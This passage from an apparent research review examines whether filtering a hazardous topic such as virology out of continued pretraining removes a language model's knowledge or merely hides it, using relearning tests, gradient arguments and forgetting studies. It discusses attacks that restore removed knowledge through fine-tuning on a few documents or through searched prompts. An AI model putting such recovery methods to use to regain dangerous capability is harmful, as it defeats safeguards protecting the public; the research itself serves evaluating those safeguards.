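3. Train both on the same documents and score them after every step. Search for the best learning rate for each model separately, because a poor choice makes any model look resistant.
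4. Record how many tokens each model needs to reach the target.
5. Repeat with the documents in a different order, to find out how much the result varies by luck.

Glarou and Jaggi followed much the same procedure to measure resistance, with 40,960 tokens in each step and three different orders of the documents. If the continued model needs $T_c$ tokens and the never-exposed model $T_n$, the savings are

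$$S = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_n}$$

The decision rule is the one in the first section's table of outcomes, except that savings point to suppression only if they are clearly larger than the variation between repeats.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model's loss on virology papers is 2.50 and the never-exposed model's is 2.80. After a run on filtered text, the base model's loss has risen to 2.74. Judged by the loss alone, the run has closed 80% of the distance to ignorance. The tester now trains both models on virology papers, in steps of 40,960 tokens, until they reach 2.50. The never-exposed model takes 60 steps, or 2.46 million tokens, and between 54 and 66 steps in the repeats. The continued model takes 15 steps, or 0.61 million tokens:

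$$S = 1 - \frac{15}{60} = 75\%$$

Some of the savings come from a head start, because the continued model began at 2.74 instead of 2.80. If the never-exposed model needed five steps to get from 2.80 to 2.74, the savings measured from the same starting score are $1-15/55$, or 73%. So nearly all the savings come from knowledge that the first score did not show, which indicates suppression. If the continued model had begun at 2.80 and taken 57 steps, the test could not have distinguished it from a model that had never been trained on the papers.

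### How much text relearning takes

Rathi and Radford ran this kind of comparison on models with 1.8 billion parameters, training each on PubMed articles until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model unlearned with RMU. A model that had medical words in its input but was not trained to predict them needed three times as many, and one trained on text with those words replaced by a placeholder needed 13 times as many. RMU fails the test against all three, but the size of the failure depends on which filtered model is the reference, and a weakly filtered reference makes the test easier to pass. The RMU model's loss also started far higher than that of any filtered model and fell steeply within a couple of steps, as one would expect if the training were undoing a disturbance instead of teaching medicine.

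Two other studies give the amounts in tokens. In both, the target is the unfiltered model's loss on held-out text about the topic.

| Study | Treatment | Tokens on the topic | Relative to document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, 254 million parameters, biology | RMU | 13 million | 0.15 |
| | Weak document filter | 85 million | 1 |
| | Strict document filter | 92 million | 1.1 |
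| | SGTM | 92 million | 1.1 |
| Glarou and Jaggi, 1 billion parameters, medicine | Document filter | 0.10 million | 1 |
| | Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| | Token filter | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| | DETER | 2.09 million | 20 |

Shilov and colleagues distinguish hidden from removed knowledge most clearly. Their RMU model recovered in 50 steps, while their filtered models took 325 or more, counting only the biology text, which they mixed with an equal amount of other text. A model can have a very high loss just because it gives certain words an extremely low probability everywhere, so before comparing losses they fitted a fixed offset for every token in each model's vocabulary.

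The token counts in Glarou and Jaggi's results are so low that small differences between models are hard to detect. At 40,960 tokens a step, 0.10 million tokens is two or three steps and 0.15 million is three or four. A continued model with savings of 50% would finish about one step ahead of the filtered one. Anyone using this set-up to judge filtered continued pretraining would need smaller steps or a harder target.

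DETER made the model relearn much more slowly than filtering alone did. After every 50 steps of training on filtered text, Glarou and Jaggi took one step of gradient ascent on medical documents, which changes the weights so that the model predicts those documents worse. They wanted slower relearning, but it does not make the knowledge any more absent than in a model that never had it, so something else about the network has changed. In *UNO* (2025), which tested models that generate images, every unlearned model regained less of the forgotten class than a retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. When a continued model relearns more slowly than the never-exposed one, general damage is a possible cause. A tester can check for it by teaching both models an unrelated subject that neither has been trained on.

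### Prose and facts

Glarou and Jaggi's figure of 0.1 million tokens is far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance* largely because they measured how well models predict articles, while *Deep Ignorance* tested models on exam questions. Many tokens in a medical article belong to common phrases, section headings and standard ways of reporting statistics. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned its medicine from educational web pages, so it had no special practice with research articles either. Even a few training steps on PubMed teach a model how such articles are written, which is probably enough to make up a deficit of 0.21.

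Their measurements support this explanation. For models up to 521 million parameters, they also tested medical questions when each filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on PubMed. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on the correct answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before the training and 1.54 higher afterwards. The filtered model now predicted medical articles as well as the unfiltered one did, but had become slightly worse at medical questions.

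A few steps of training also probably don't cover the answers to O'Brien and colleagues' questions, since a hundred thousand tokens is perhaps twenty research articles. Their attack may also have trained the model more slowly, because they used a single learning rate, while Glarou and Jaggi searched for the fastest one for each model. Some of the 305 million tokens may therefore reflect slow training as well as missing knowledge.

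The amount of text needed for relearning also depends on the kind of prose in the test. Shilov and colleagues also measured loss, but their filtered models needed about 90 million tokens to catch up with the unfiltered model. They had trained the unfiltered model on Wikipedia's biology articles and tested it on more of them, so the filtered models had to learn both the style and the subject matter of the test. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token corpus, or roughly 137 million tokens, so relearning took about two thirds as much biology as the original training contained.

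A tester of filtered continued pretraining should track accuracy on factual questions as well as loss on prose. Loss gives a smooth signal even in small models, where accuracy may stay at chance, but it can recover before the model recovers the facts.

### When the test teaches the answers

Feng and colleagues' experiment with invented authors shows that training on the retained text can teach a removed topic. A rise in accuracy after such training is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless a never-exposed model improves less from the same training. This control is more important for filtered continued pretraining, because the whole run consists of retained text. A continued model will have read more of that text than a never-exposed model that stopped earlier, and it could pick up hints about the topic while it forgets the details. For a fair comparison, the never-exposed model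 should get the same extra run before the relearning test begins.

The form of the text used to test for relearning can matter as much as its subject. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested models that had unlearned TOFU answers through 50 steps of gradient ascent. Further training on text about the same topic restored nothing, however long it lasted, while text with similar sentence structure restored the missing keywords in a few steps. Feng and colleagues found that models tended to recover from fewer samples when the relearning text had the same format as the text used for unlearning. A tester who tries only one kind of document could therefore mistake hidden knowledge for removed knowledge.

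Whether knowledge appears removed or hidden can also depend on how answers are scored. Feng and colleagues retrained unlearned models and tested them on WMDP-Bio. Accuracy tended to return to the base model's level when the models answered with a letter. It often did not return to that level when the researchers compared the probabilities of the written-out answers, especially after negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to make chosen answers less likely. The letter scores may partly reflect a recovered ability to take multiple-choice tests.

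Testers can also search for a prompt that brings the knowledge out. This doesn't change the weights, but the prompt may itself supply information. Feng and colleagues calculate that a prompt of 100 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, can carry about 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,430 bits, so in principle the prompt could contain them. Using a model trained to memorise the test, they built a prompt that raised another model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The original attack, however, used fewer than ten questions, so it is much less clear how the answers to the others would have got into its prompt.

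Testing a network's internals avoids some of these problems but introduces others. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) takes the original image classifier's internal features for a class, inserts them into an unlearned version, and checks whether the later layers recognise the class again. If they do, the method counts the class as suppressed. But the inserted features carry information of their own, so this test also needs a control model that was never exposed to the class. Simpler probes can mislead too. Rathi and Radford found that a linear probe could pick out medical words inside their filtered models almost as well as inside the unfiltered one. The filtered models evidently represented whether a word was medical without containing much medical knowledge. When the probe had to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, it did much worse on the models trained with token filtering.

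## Why does further training without a topic erase so little of it?

A base model stores its knowledge of a topic in its weights, so it can lose that knowledge only if training changes them. Training on filtered text could erase the knowledge through gradients that happen to weaken it, through weight decay (which shrinks every weight a little at each step), or through random differences between batches. These effects are probably all small over a run as short as a billion tokens.

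### One step on retained text

The training rule largely determines how a step on retained text affects the model's knowledge of the removed topic. The argument below is derived from that rule rather than from experiments.

Write $g_R$ for the gradient of the loss on retained text and $g_F$ for the gradient of the loss on the topic's documents. A step on retained text changes the weights by $-\alpha g_R$. If the step is small, the topic's loss changes by its slope times the movement:

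$$\Delta L_F \approx g_F\cdot(-\alpha g_R) = -\alpha\, g_F\cdot g_R$$

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

If the gradients are aligned, their dot product is positive and the topic's loss falls, so the model gets better at a subject that is no longer in its training data. For example, a textbook chapter on how cells make proteins probably improves predictions about viruses. This may be why Maiwald and colleagues' filtered protein model improved on viral mutations after training on non-viral ones.

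If the gradients are orthogonal, their dot product is zero and the step doesn't change the topic's loss. The gradients from football reports and virology texts may be nearly orthogonal.

Training on retained text raises the topic's loss only if the two gradients are opposed, which happens when the retained text requires a different answer in a context it shares with the topic. If the cosine between the gradients is −0.1, a step raises the topic's loss a tenth as much as a step of the same length in the direction that raises it fastest.

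### A fully converged model

There is one case in which theory alone gives the sign. Suppose that pretraining ran until the loss on the full corpus reached a minimum, so that its gradient is zero. That loss is the weighted average $(1-f)L_R + fL_F$, where $f$ is the removed topic's share of the tokens. Therefore

$$(1-f)\,g_R + f g_F = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_R = -\frac{f}{1-f}\,g_F$$

and one step on retained text gives

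$$\Delta L_F \approx \alpha\,\frac{f}{1-f}\,\lVert g_F\rVert^2$$

This is positive unless $g_F$ is zero, so a converged model does begin to forget the topic, but slowly. If $f$ is 9%, close to the share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter deleted, the factor $f/(1-f)$ is about 0.1, so gradient ascent on the topic at the same learning rate would raise its loss about ten times as fast. For a topic that makes up 1% of the corpus, the factor is about 0.01.

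An invented example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose that after "the sample contained", the next word is always "virus" in the topic's documents and always "water" in the retained text, and that 9% of the phrase's occurrences are in the topic's documents. A converged model gives "virus" a probability of 0.09. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a word's raw score is the word's probability, minus 1 if that word is correct. Each occurrence in retained text therefore pushes the score of "virus" down in proportion to 0.09, while each occurrence in the topic's documents had pushed it up in proportion to 0.91, a ratio of about 0.1. Given long enough, the model would stop predicting "virus" after this phrase. It could still predict the word in the middle of a virology paper, where the context makes the subject clear and retained text supplies no other next word.

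The same equation also explains why some weights do not change. If the retained loss does not depend on a certain weight, the corresponding entry in $g_R$ is zero, and at convergence the entry in $g_F$ must be zero too. The original training has already fitted that weight to the topic's documents, and further training on retained text produces no gradient to move it.

### What the gradients look like in practice

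Developers stop training long before a large model converges, so the sign of the dot product has to be measured. *PiKE* (Li, Deng et al., 2025) measured it while pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on six kinds of English text. The cosines between gradients started high and fell during training. They seldom dropped below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between the English sources.

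If a model had converged on data split into retained text and the topic, the cosine between the two gradients would be exactly −1, so these models were far from converged. A typical step on one kind of text helped the others or left them about the same. However, the categories were broad, and all of them were still in the training data. Dual-use biology overlaps heavily with the biology that remains after filtering, which probably makes their gradients more aligned. The gradients could become more opposed once the topic has been absent for a while.

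Gradients can also conflict in parts of the model when the cosine for the whole model is near zero. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) compared gradients for mathematics and question answering during reinforcement learning. The overall cosine stayed close to zero, but the gradients consistently conflicted in some parts of the network and consistently agreed in others. These effects would cancel out in the formula above. They may not cancel under Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and so gives more influence to weights with small gradients. The formula should then use the dot product between $g_F$ and the rescaled step, which can differ in sign from $g_F\cdot g_R$.

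### How much weight decay removes

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, give its update rule, which amounts to

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta - \alpha u$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay and $u$ is Adam's rescaled average of recent gradients. If retained text never produces a gradient for a weight, only the first term changes it. After $n$ steps at a constant learning rate, the share of the weight that remains is

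$$(1-\alpha\lambda)^n$$

A typical value of $\lambda$ is 0.1, which *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) used in its midtraining experiments. The table applies the formula to several runs, with batches of 4.2 million tokens, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Learning rate | Steps | Tokens | Share of the weight left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 0.998 |
| 0.0003 | 240 | 1 billion | 0.993 |
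| 0.0003 | 10,000 | 42 billion | 0.74 |
| 0.0003 | 100,000 | 420 billion | 0.05 |

These figures overstate the shrinkage in most real runs, because the learning rate usually falls over time. A 26% reduction in a weight's size also doesn't mean that the model has lost 26% of the topic, because the right answer to a question may still score higher than the alternatives after all the scores have shrunk.

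Decay acts on every weight, but retained text repairs the ones it uses. Take a single weight $w$ whose best value for retained text is $w^*$, and let $h$ measure how sharply the retained loss rises as $w$ moves away from that value. Under plain gradient descent with decay, the two forces balance when

$$h(w^*-w)=\lambda w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w=\frac{h}{h+\lambda}\,w^*$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the weight settles at 99% of its best value when $h=10$ and shrinks to zero, given enough steps, when $h=0$. Decay can therefore erase only weights that don't help the model predict the filtered text. To answer questions about viruses, a model also relies on grammar, chemistry, statistics and general biology, and training on filtered text keeps restoring the weights behind those.

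### Random drift

Even in the orthogonal case, further training erases a little of the topic. Every batch is a small sample, so its gradient differs from the average, and these differences move the weights even when the model has nothing left to learn from the retained text. Near a minimum of the topic's loss, moving the weights in almost any direction raises that loss slightly.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, studied this drift in small transformers, using an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions. After pretraining, they deleted half of the expansions and continued training on sequences that used only the rest. The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions almost entirely. But when a sequence contained a deleted expansion, the models still treated it as equivalent to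 the remaining ones and used it to predict what came next. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

The loss of the deleted forms from the output and the later loss of the internal representations depended differently on the learning rate. Adam makes each step about the same size, $\alpha$, whatever the size of the gradient. In $n$ steps, a steady push moves a weight about $\alpha n$, whereas random pushes partly cancel and move it only about $\alpha\sqrt{n}$. The number of steps needed to move a weight a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\alpha$ for a steady push and to $1/\alpha^2$ for random pushes. At three learning rates, the loss from the output matched the $1/\alpha$ rule, and the loss of the internal representations matched the $1/\alpha^2$ rule. By this reasoning, lowering the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.00002 would make a steady push take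 15 times as many steps and random pushes 225 times as many.

Luo and colleagues also changed the loss function so that forms the model had already suppressed no longer produced a gradient. The representations decayed just as before, which is good evidence that noise was responsible. Strong weight decay could erase representations sooner, in about $1/(\alpha\lambda)$ steps. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.0003 and a weight decay $\lambda$ of 0.1, that is about 33,000 steps, or 140 billion tokens in batches of 4.2 million.

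They found a similar pattern in an eight-layer model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model nearly stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training, but its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about step 100. The model recovered French immediately when they put it back into the training data before that point, and relearned it more slowly afterwards. By the relearning test, the model first suppressed French and later began to lose it.

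A removed topic would probably fade more slowly than French did. French made up about half of the training passages, so $f=0.5$ and the factor $f/(1-f)$ is 1, ten times its value for a 9% topic. Choosing English at the start of every passage also constantly trains the model to avoid French, but filtered text provides no comparable training to avoid virology, because virology papers and ordinary biology papers use mostly the same words. The model was also small, so its 100 steps are a poor guide to the timing in a large model. Luo and colleagues tried narrower changes, to code formatting, in models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and saw the separation between the two timescales only in some cases.

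### Little new material to interfere

Neural networks can forget very quickly when they learn something new, but filtered continued pretraining gives them little new to learn, because even O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter left more than 90% of the documents unchanged. The base model learned the topic while training on that same text, so its weights already fit both the topic and the remaining text.

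The kind of new material matters as well as the amount. In *Retentive or Forgetful?*, Cao, Tang and colleagues (2023) taught 23 types of fact, such as people's native languages and the makers of products, one after another to the older language models BERT and GPT-2. Versions without pretraining forgot each type almost as soon as they learned the next, while pretrained versions gradually came to retain them all over repeated rounds. Longer pretraining improved retention. The pretrained versions forgot the most when the new facts were closely related to the old ones. If virology is filtered out of the further training text, the remaining biology is therefore the text most likely to make the model forget virology, but it is also the text most likely to help with the topic.

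*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model of memory to offer an explanation for why individual facts are lost slowly. Each fact links a key, which represents the question, to an answer. The keys share a common part, but their fact-specific parts are nearly at right angles to each other, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many such directions. Learning a new fact therefore changes the specific part of an old one only slightly. The output weights for an old answer also change little, because they receive a gradient only while the model gives that answer some probability on the new questions, which it soon stops doing. These small changes add up and slowly erode the old facts. This erosion is separate from a faster collapse in recall, which can reverse itself.

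Repetitive training seems to make a model forget more than varied training does. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B one invented fact, followed by ten others. When they taught the later facts by repeating the same statements, the model answered about 8% of the questions about the original fact correctly. When they used varied restatements, questions and examples, it answered about 46% correctly. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference. Web text is far more varied than either set of examples, so training on it may be an especially poor way to make a model forget, although the experiment did not test this.

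### Measured forgetting curves

The early measurements tracked how well a model remembered text it was trained on only briefly during pretraining. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) paused training, trained the model once on a held-out set of Wikipedia text, and then resumed. It measured how often the model's top prediction for the next token was correct on that set. This accuracy dropped quickly, then more and more slowly, towards a level the paper called the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. Repeating the text several times in a row raised the baseline slightly, while spreading the repetitions out made hardly any difference.

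Some of this floor, and some of its rise with model size, must be ordinary skill at predicting English rather than memory of the held-out text. A model that had never trained on that text would also predict many of its tokens correctly, and a larger model would predict more of them. The loss on the held-out text could also keep rising after the number of correct predictions had levelled off, so the model was still becoming less certain.

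Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, avoided part of this problem by measuring change from the model's starting point. They inserted passages about invented people, places and governments into the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each passage raised the probability of the facts in it, and the gain then faded. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the share of the original gain in log-probability that remains. Between $t_1$ and $t_2$ steps after the last exposure, it changes by

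$$\Delta \mathcal{R}\approx -a\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{t_2}{t_1}\right)$$

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula is linear in the logarithm of time. For the 7-billion-parameter model, $a$ was between 0.14 and 0.26. When $a$ is 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, another quarter between 100 and 1,000, and another between 1,000 and 10,000.

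They followed the facts for about 1,500 steps and extrapolated to the point where the gain would reach zero. For repeated passages in a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, that point would come after about 105 billion more tokens. With batches one sixteenth the size, it would come after only 2.8 billion. The difference is much smaller in steps, roughly 25,000 against 11,000. Forgetting apparently depends more on the number of updates than on the amount of text, and smaller batches also make each update noisier.

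These figures give a rough forecast for a removed topic. Assume that the topic appeared evenly throughout a long pretraining run, that every encounter added the same amount to the model's knowledge, and that each addition fades independently until it disappears after $\tau$ steps. After $m$ steps without the topic, adding up what is left of each contribution gives

$$\text{share lost}=\frac{m}{\tau}\left(1+\ln\frac{\tau}{m}\right)$$

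With $\tau=25{,}000$, a run of 240 steps, or one billion tokens, would erase about 5%. A run of 2,400 steps would erase 32%, and one of 10,000 steps, or 42 billion tokens, would erase 77%. The model learned most of the material long before pretraining ended, so a short run adds little to the time it has already had to forget it. The calculation is crude, and it probably overstates how much of a real topic a long run would erase, because it is based on invented facts that have no connection with the rest of the corpus. With a real topic, the retained text would keep reinforcing much of the related knowledge.

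Later work on test questions gives a similar timescale. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) inserted benchmark questions into the training of OLMo-7B four times, which raised its accuracy on them by an average of 17 percentage points. After 25,000 more steps of ordinary pretraining, 87% of that gain had disappeared. In a 124-million-parameter model, even questions repeated 144 times left no measurable advantage after 12.5 billion tokens of other text. The 7-billion-parameter model took about six times as many steps to forget as a 1-billion-parameter model, close to the ratio of their sizes. If that pattern continued, very large models would need extremely long runs to forget.

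Bordt and colleagues found that examples faded at least as fast as the total weight decay would predict, so the calculation in the table gives a minimum speed for this kind of forgetting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) also found that models pretrained with stronger decay did better on their training text than on new text by a smaller margin. But the models in Bordt and colleagues' experiments best remembered examples that recurred throughout training, as documents on a real topic do. They remembered these better than even examples from near the end of training.

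*Hubble* (2025), a set of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, supports the finding that a model can forget inserted text once that text no longer appears in training. How well a model memorized the text depended on how often it appeared relative to the size of the corpus.

A model can still give a statement of a fact some of the probability it gained in training after the model can no longer answer questions about that fact. O'Neill and colleagues also taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, by repetition. They looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact but later failed every question about it. In the median case, a statement of the fact kept 69% of the log-probability it had gained when the model learned the fact.

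A model can also forget a document without forgetting its subject. Bergsma and colleagues tested fully trained models, with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters, on the batches used to train them. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen. They had forgotten the details of those early documents but kept the general knowledge they used to predict new ones. In ordinary pretraining, later documents on a subject maintain that general knowledge. Filtered text cannot maintain the details of a removed topic, but it does maintain knowledge of the neighbouring science, from which a model can predict much of what a new document on the topic contains.

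## Does knowledge lost through disuse come back faster than it was learned?

Neural networks do relearn lost material faster than they learned it, but in the experiments closest to filtered continued pretraining they needed less than a fifth fewer training steps. The savings in the relearning test compare two models, but the original measure compares a learner with its own first attempt:

$$S = 1-\frac{T_{\text{relearn}}}{T_{\text{first}}}$$

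For a language model, $T_{\text{first}}$ is hard to observe because the model first learned the topic while also learning English and thousands of other subjects. Experimenters therefore usually measure how long a model that was never exposed to the topic takes to learn it. Using the model's own first attempt as the baseline would overstate how much it remembers, since practice also makes a network faster at learning new things. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) taught an image network ten related tasks one after another. From the third task on, each task took less training than the one before, although the network had no memory of it.

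### From nonsense syllables to neural networks

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), used savings to detect memories too weak for recall. He learned lists of 13 meaningless syllables until he could recite them twice without a mistake, then relearned them after intervals of between 19 minutes and 31 days. He saved 58% of the work after 19 minutes, 34% after a day and about a fifth after a month. Where $t$ is the time in minutes, his results roughly fit

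$$S = \frac{1.84}{(\log_{10} t)^{1.25}+1.84}$$

Extended to a year, Ebbinghaus's formula gives savings of 17%, only about four points below its value for a month. He offered the formula only as a summary of his own results, but *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports a similar curve from one person who spent 70 hours on the task.

Early neural networks seemed to forget much more completely. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a network that learned to add one to other numbers and then practised different sums. After 15 rounds of the new practice, it got all the old sums wrong. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) applied Ebbinghaus's measure, timing how long networks took to relearn material that new training had apparently erased. Like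 people, the networks relearned the material faster than they had first learned it, so wrong answers alone did not prove that the old learning was gone.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, found that a network can recover old material without practising all of it. They taught a small network 100 random pairs of inputs and outputs, then taught it five new pairs, which disturbed its memory of the first 100. When they retrained it on some of the original pairs, the pairs they left out at first improved almost as much as the retrained ones, even when they retrained it on only ten.

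Hinton and Plaut explain the effect with a network of two weights. Each association the network must remember restricts the weights to a line, and the point where two lines cross satisfies both associations. If later learning pushes the weights away from that point in a random direction, a small step straight towards one line will, more often than not, also bring them closer to the other. The benefit disappears if the lines are at right angles, because a step towards one line leaves the distance to the other unchanged. *Free-Lunch Learning* (2007) proves that such recovery follows from storing many associations in the same weights, and that it becomes more likely as the number of weights grows.

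An attacker trying to restore a removed topic may therefore need only a sample of its documents. Harvey and Stone (1996) found in *Unicycling Helps Your French* that learning unrelated associations can usually improve imperfect recall of old ones. Training on filtered text might likewise improve recall of the removed topic, although a base model that has barely forgotten the topic has little to recover.

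In Davidson and Mozer's experiment, the retraining a task needed fell roughly as a power of the number of times the network had practised it. The network also forgot a task more slowly after practice stopped if it had practised it more often. A subject that recurs throughout pretraining gets a lot of this spaced practice, which is one reason to expect a larger speedup in relearning for real topics than for facts a model learned in a single short session.

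### Speech models that lost a language

Among studies that measure how much faster models relearn something than never-exposed models learn it, *Lost but not erased* (Plantinga, Moore and colleagues, 2026) is the closest analogue to filtered continued pretraining. The researchers wanted to understand why people adopted abroad as young children often keep traces of a birth language they can no longer speak or understand. They trained speech recognition models on one language, then switched all of the training data to another.

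The models had 109 million parameters and learned from about 1,000 hours of recorded speech in each language. A 12-layer encoder turned the sound into features, and a decoder used those features and the preceding text to predict the next piece of a word. In the main example, Plantinga and colleagues trained a model on German for 8,400 updates, then on French until it was about as good as a model trained only on French. They did not decay the learning rate after its initial rise, so any trace of German could not have survived just because the later updates were too small to remove it.

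German recognition collapsed within 4,000 updates. The old German decoder, kept frozen and connected to the changing encoder, then predicted 25.9% of the word pieces correctly. It scored 25.4% when given scrambled sound features, so almost all of its correct predictions came from the preceding text rather than the sound. The collapse does not establish that the encoder had lost the information needed to recognize German, because a frozen decoder can also fail when the encoder changes how it represents sounds.

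In a second test, Plantinga and colleagues found that some of the German remained. They trained a linear probe to identify German speech sounds from each layer's activity. The probe did better on the model that had once learned German than on the French-only model, especially in the first four layers. The early layers also still organised German recordings a little more like a German model does, and this resemblance stopped fading after about 15,000 updates on French.

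The models were then trained on German. The model with earlier German training reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 16.2%). It needed 12.8% fewer steps than a second control, which had learned English before French and so had also changed languages, but had no earlier German training. The two figures imply that learning English first saved less than 2% of the steps, so most of the benefit came from the earlier German training.

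Plantinga and colleagues exchanged groups of encoder layers between the formerly German model and the French-only one to find where the trace of German lay. They trained the combined models on French for 2,000 steps so the parts could adjust to each other, then again timed how long they took to relearn German. Exchanging the first four layers reduced the difference between the models the most. These layers detect basic features of sound, which the middle layers combine into recognisable speech sounds. Plantinga and colleagues write in one place that the advantage disappeared and in another that a significant part of it was lost, but both descriptions place most of the useful trace in the early layers. They suggest that later layers come to depend on these basic features, so training reuses the features instead of replacing them.

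A saving of 14% is real but modest. By comparison, the model that Shilov and colleagues unlearned with RMU relearned biology with about 85% less text than their weakly filtered model needed. Completely replacing the training data apparently removed much more of what the speech model had learned than RMU removed from the language model, although the two experiments differ in almost every other way.

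Filtered continued pretraining changes the data far less, because most documents remain and share much of their language and science with the removed ones. The speech model received no German at all and had to learn a new vocabulary. Its savings are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate those of a base model after a short run on filtered text.

The amount of early training matters too. The German resemblance in the first layers, averaged across several pairs of languages, peaked when the models had trained on the first language for about 5,000 to 6,700 updates, then declined slightly by 8,400. Plantinga and colleagues did not report whether savings followed the same pattern, and their longest first stage was well short of full training. So we cannot infer from the experiment how much a model would retain of a topic it had trained on for trillions of tokens.

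### Savings for a single fact

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, found savings of a similar size for individual facts. The experiment used the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and invented facts, such as the chemical element associated with a made-up name. One version of the model learned the right answer, a control version saw the same names and answers but never paired, and a third version learned a wrong answer to the same question.

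Zhou then trained every version on a stream of about 3,000 new facts without repeating the old ones. After 100 steps, the model that had learned the right answers had lost much of its advantage. When Zhou taught the facts again, this model needed about 0.69 fewer updates than the control. Unfamiliar facts took a median of 3.7 to 4.0 updates, so the earlier learning saved roughly 18% of the updates. Learning a wrong answer first gave no detectable benefit, which suggests that the savings came from having learned the particular fact, not from practice with the question.

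The model had only partly forgotten the facts, which complicates the result. When relearning began, it still favoured the correct answers more than the control did. Zhou adjusted for this head start in two ways, and the relearning advantage remained. An attempt to force deeper forgetting brought the two models' answers close together, but only by damaging both models so badly that they could barely predict text.

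The amount of forgetting also poorly predicted how much faster the model relearned the old facts. Between steps 50 and 250, its remaining advantage on those facts fell and then partly recovered, while the extra speed of relearning stayed almost constant. A low score in the middle of a filtered run could therefore overstate how much of the topic the model had lost.

### How forgetting can reverse itself

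Palit and colleagues explain how recall can fall and return even when the model never sees the old facts again. They trained a small transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. For each question, such as a person's home town, half the possible answers went to group A and the other half to group B. Then they trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

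Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned much about the new people, partly recovered as the model learned about them, and then slowly declined. When the answers for the new people came from both halves, recall of group A declined slowly without collapsing first.

Palit and colleagues reproduced this pattern in their simple memory model, where the key for fact $i$ combines the common part with the fact's own part:

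$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The common part $\mu$ might represent the wording "The home town of ... is", and $e_i$ the person's name. $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. One weight matrix turns each key into a hidden state, $h_i=W_1k_i$. The model then normalizes that state to a fixed length and uses a second matrix to score the possible answers.

At the start of the new training, the model spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers. Every new fact requires it to move probability towards group B's half, so their errors all push in one direction. If $\bar\delta$ is the average error on the new facts, an old hidden state moves approximately as

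$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt}=-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

All of the old states shift together, so the differences between them, which identify each person's answer, barely change. But answers from group B's half now score higher than those from group A's. At the lowest point of the collapse, the simple model still ranked most of the correct answers first among the answers in group A's half.

Normalization first deepens the collapse and later reverses it. Suppose the part of a hidden state that identifies a fact has length 1, and a common shift of length 3 appears at right angles to it. The state now has length $\sqrt{10}$, so rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to about 0.32. Weakening that part reduces the loss at first, because the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the correct answers, the shift weakens those too, and training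 starts to remove it.

Palit and colleagues write this change as an equation. Let $s$ be the length of the common shift, $\sigma$ the length of the part specific to each fact, and $d$ the number of dimensions. Let $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measure how much the shared and specific parts favour the correct new answers over the model's current guesses. Then

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

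At first $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, so the shift grows. Once the model has learned to choose from the right half, $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ falls to about zero. As the model learns the individual facts, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive and the shift shrinks. Without normalization, the term containing $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ disappears, so nothing reduces the shift.

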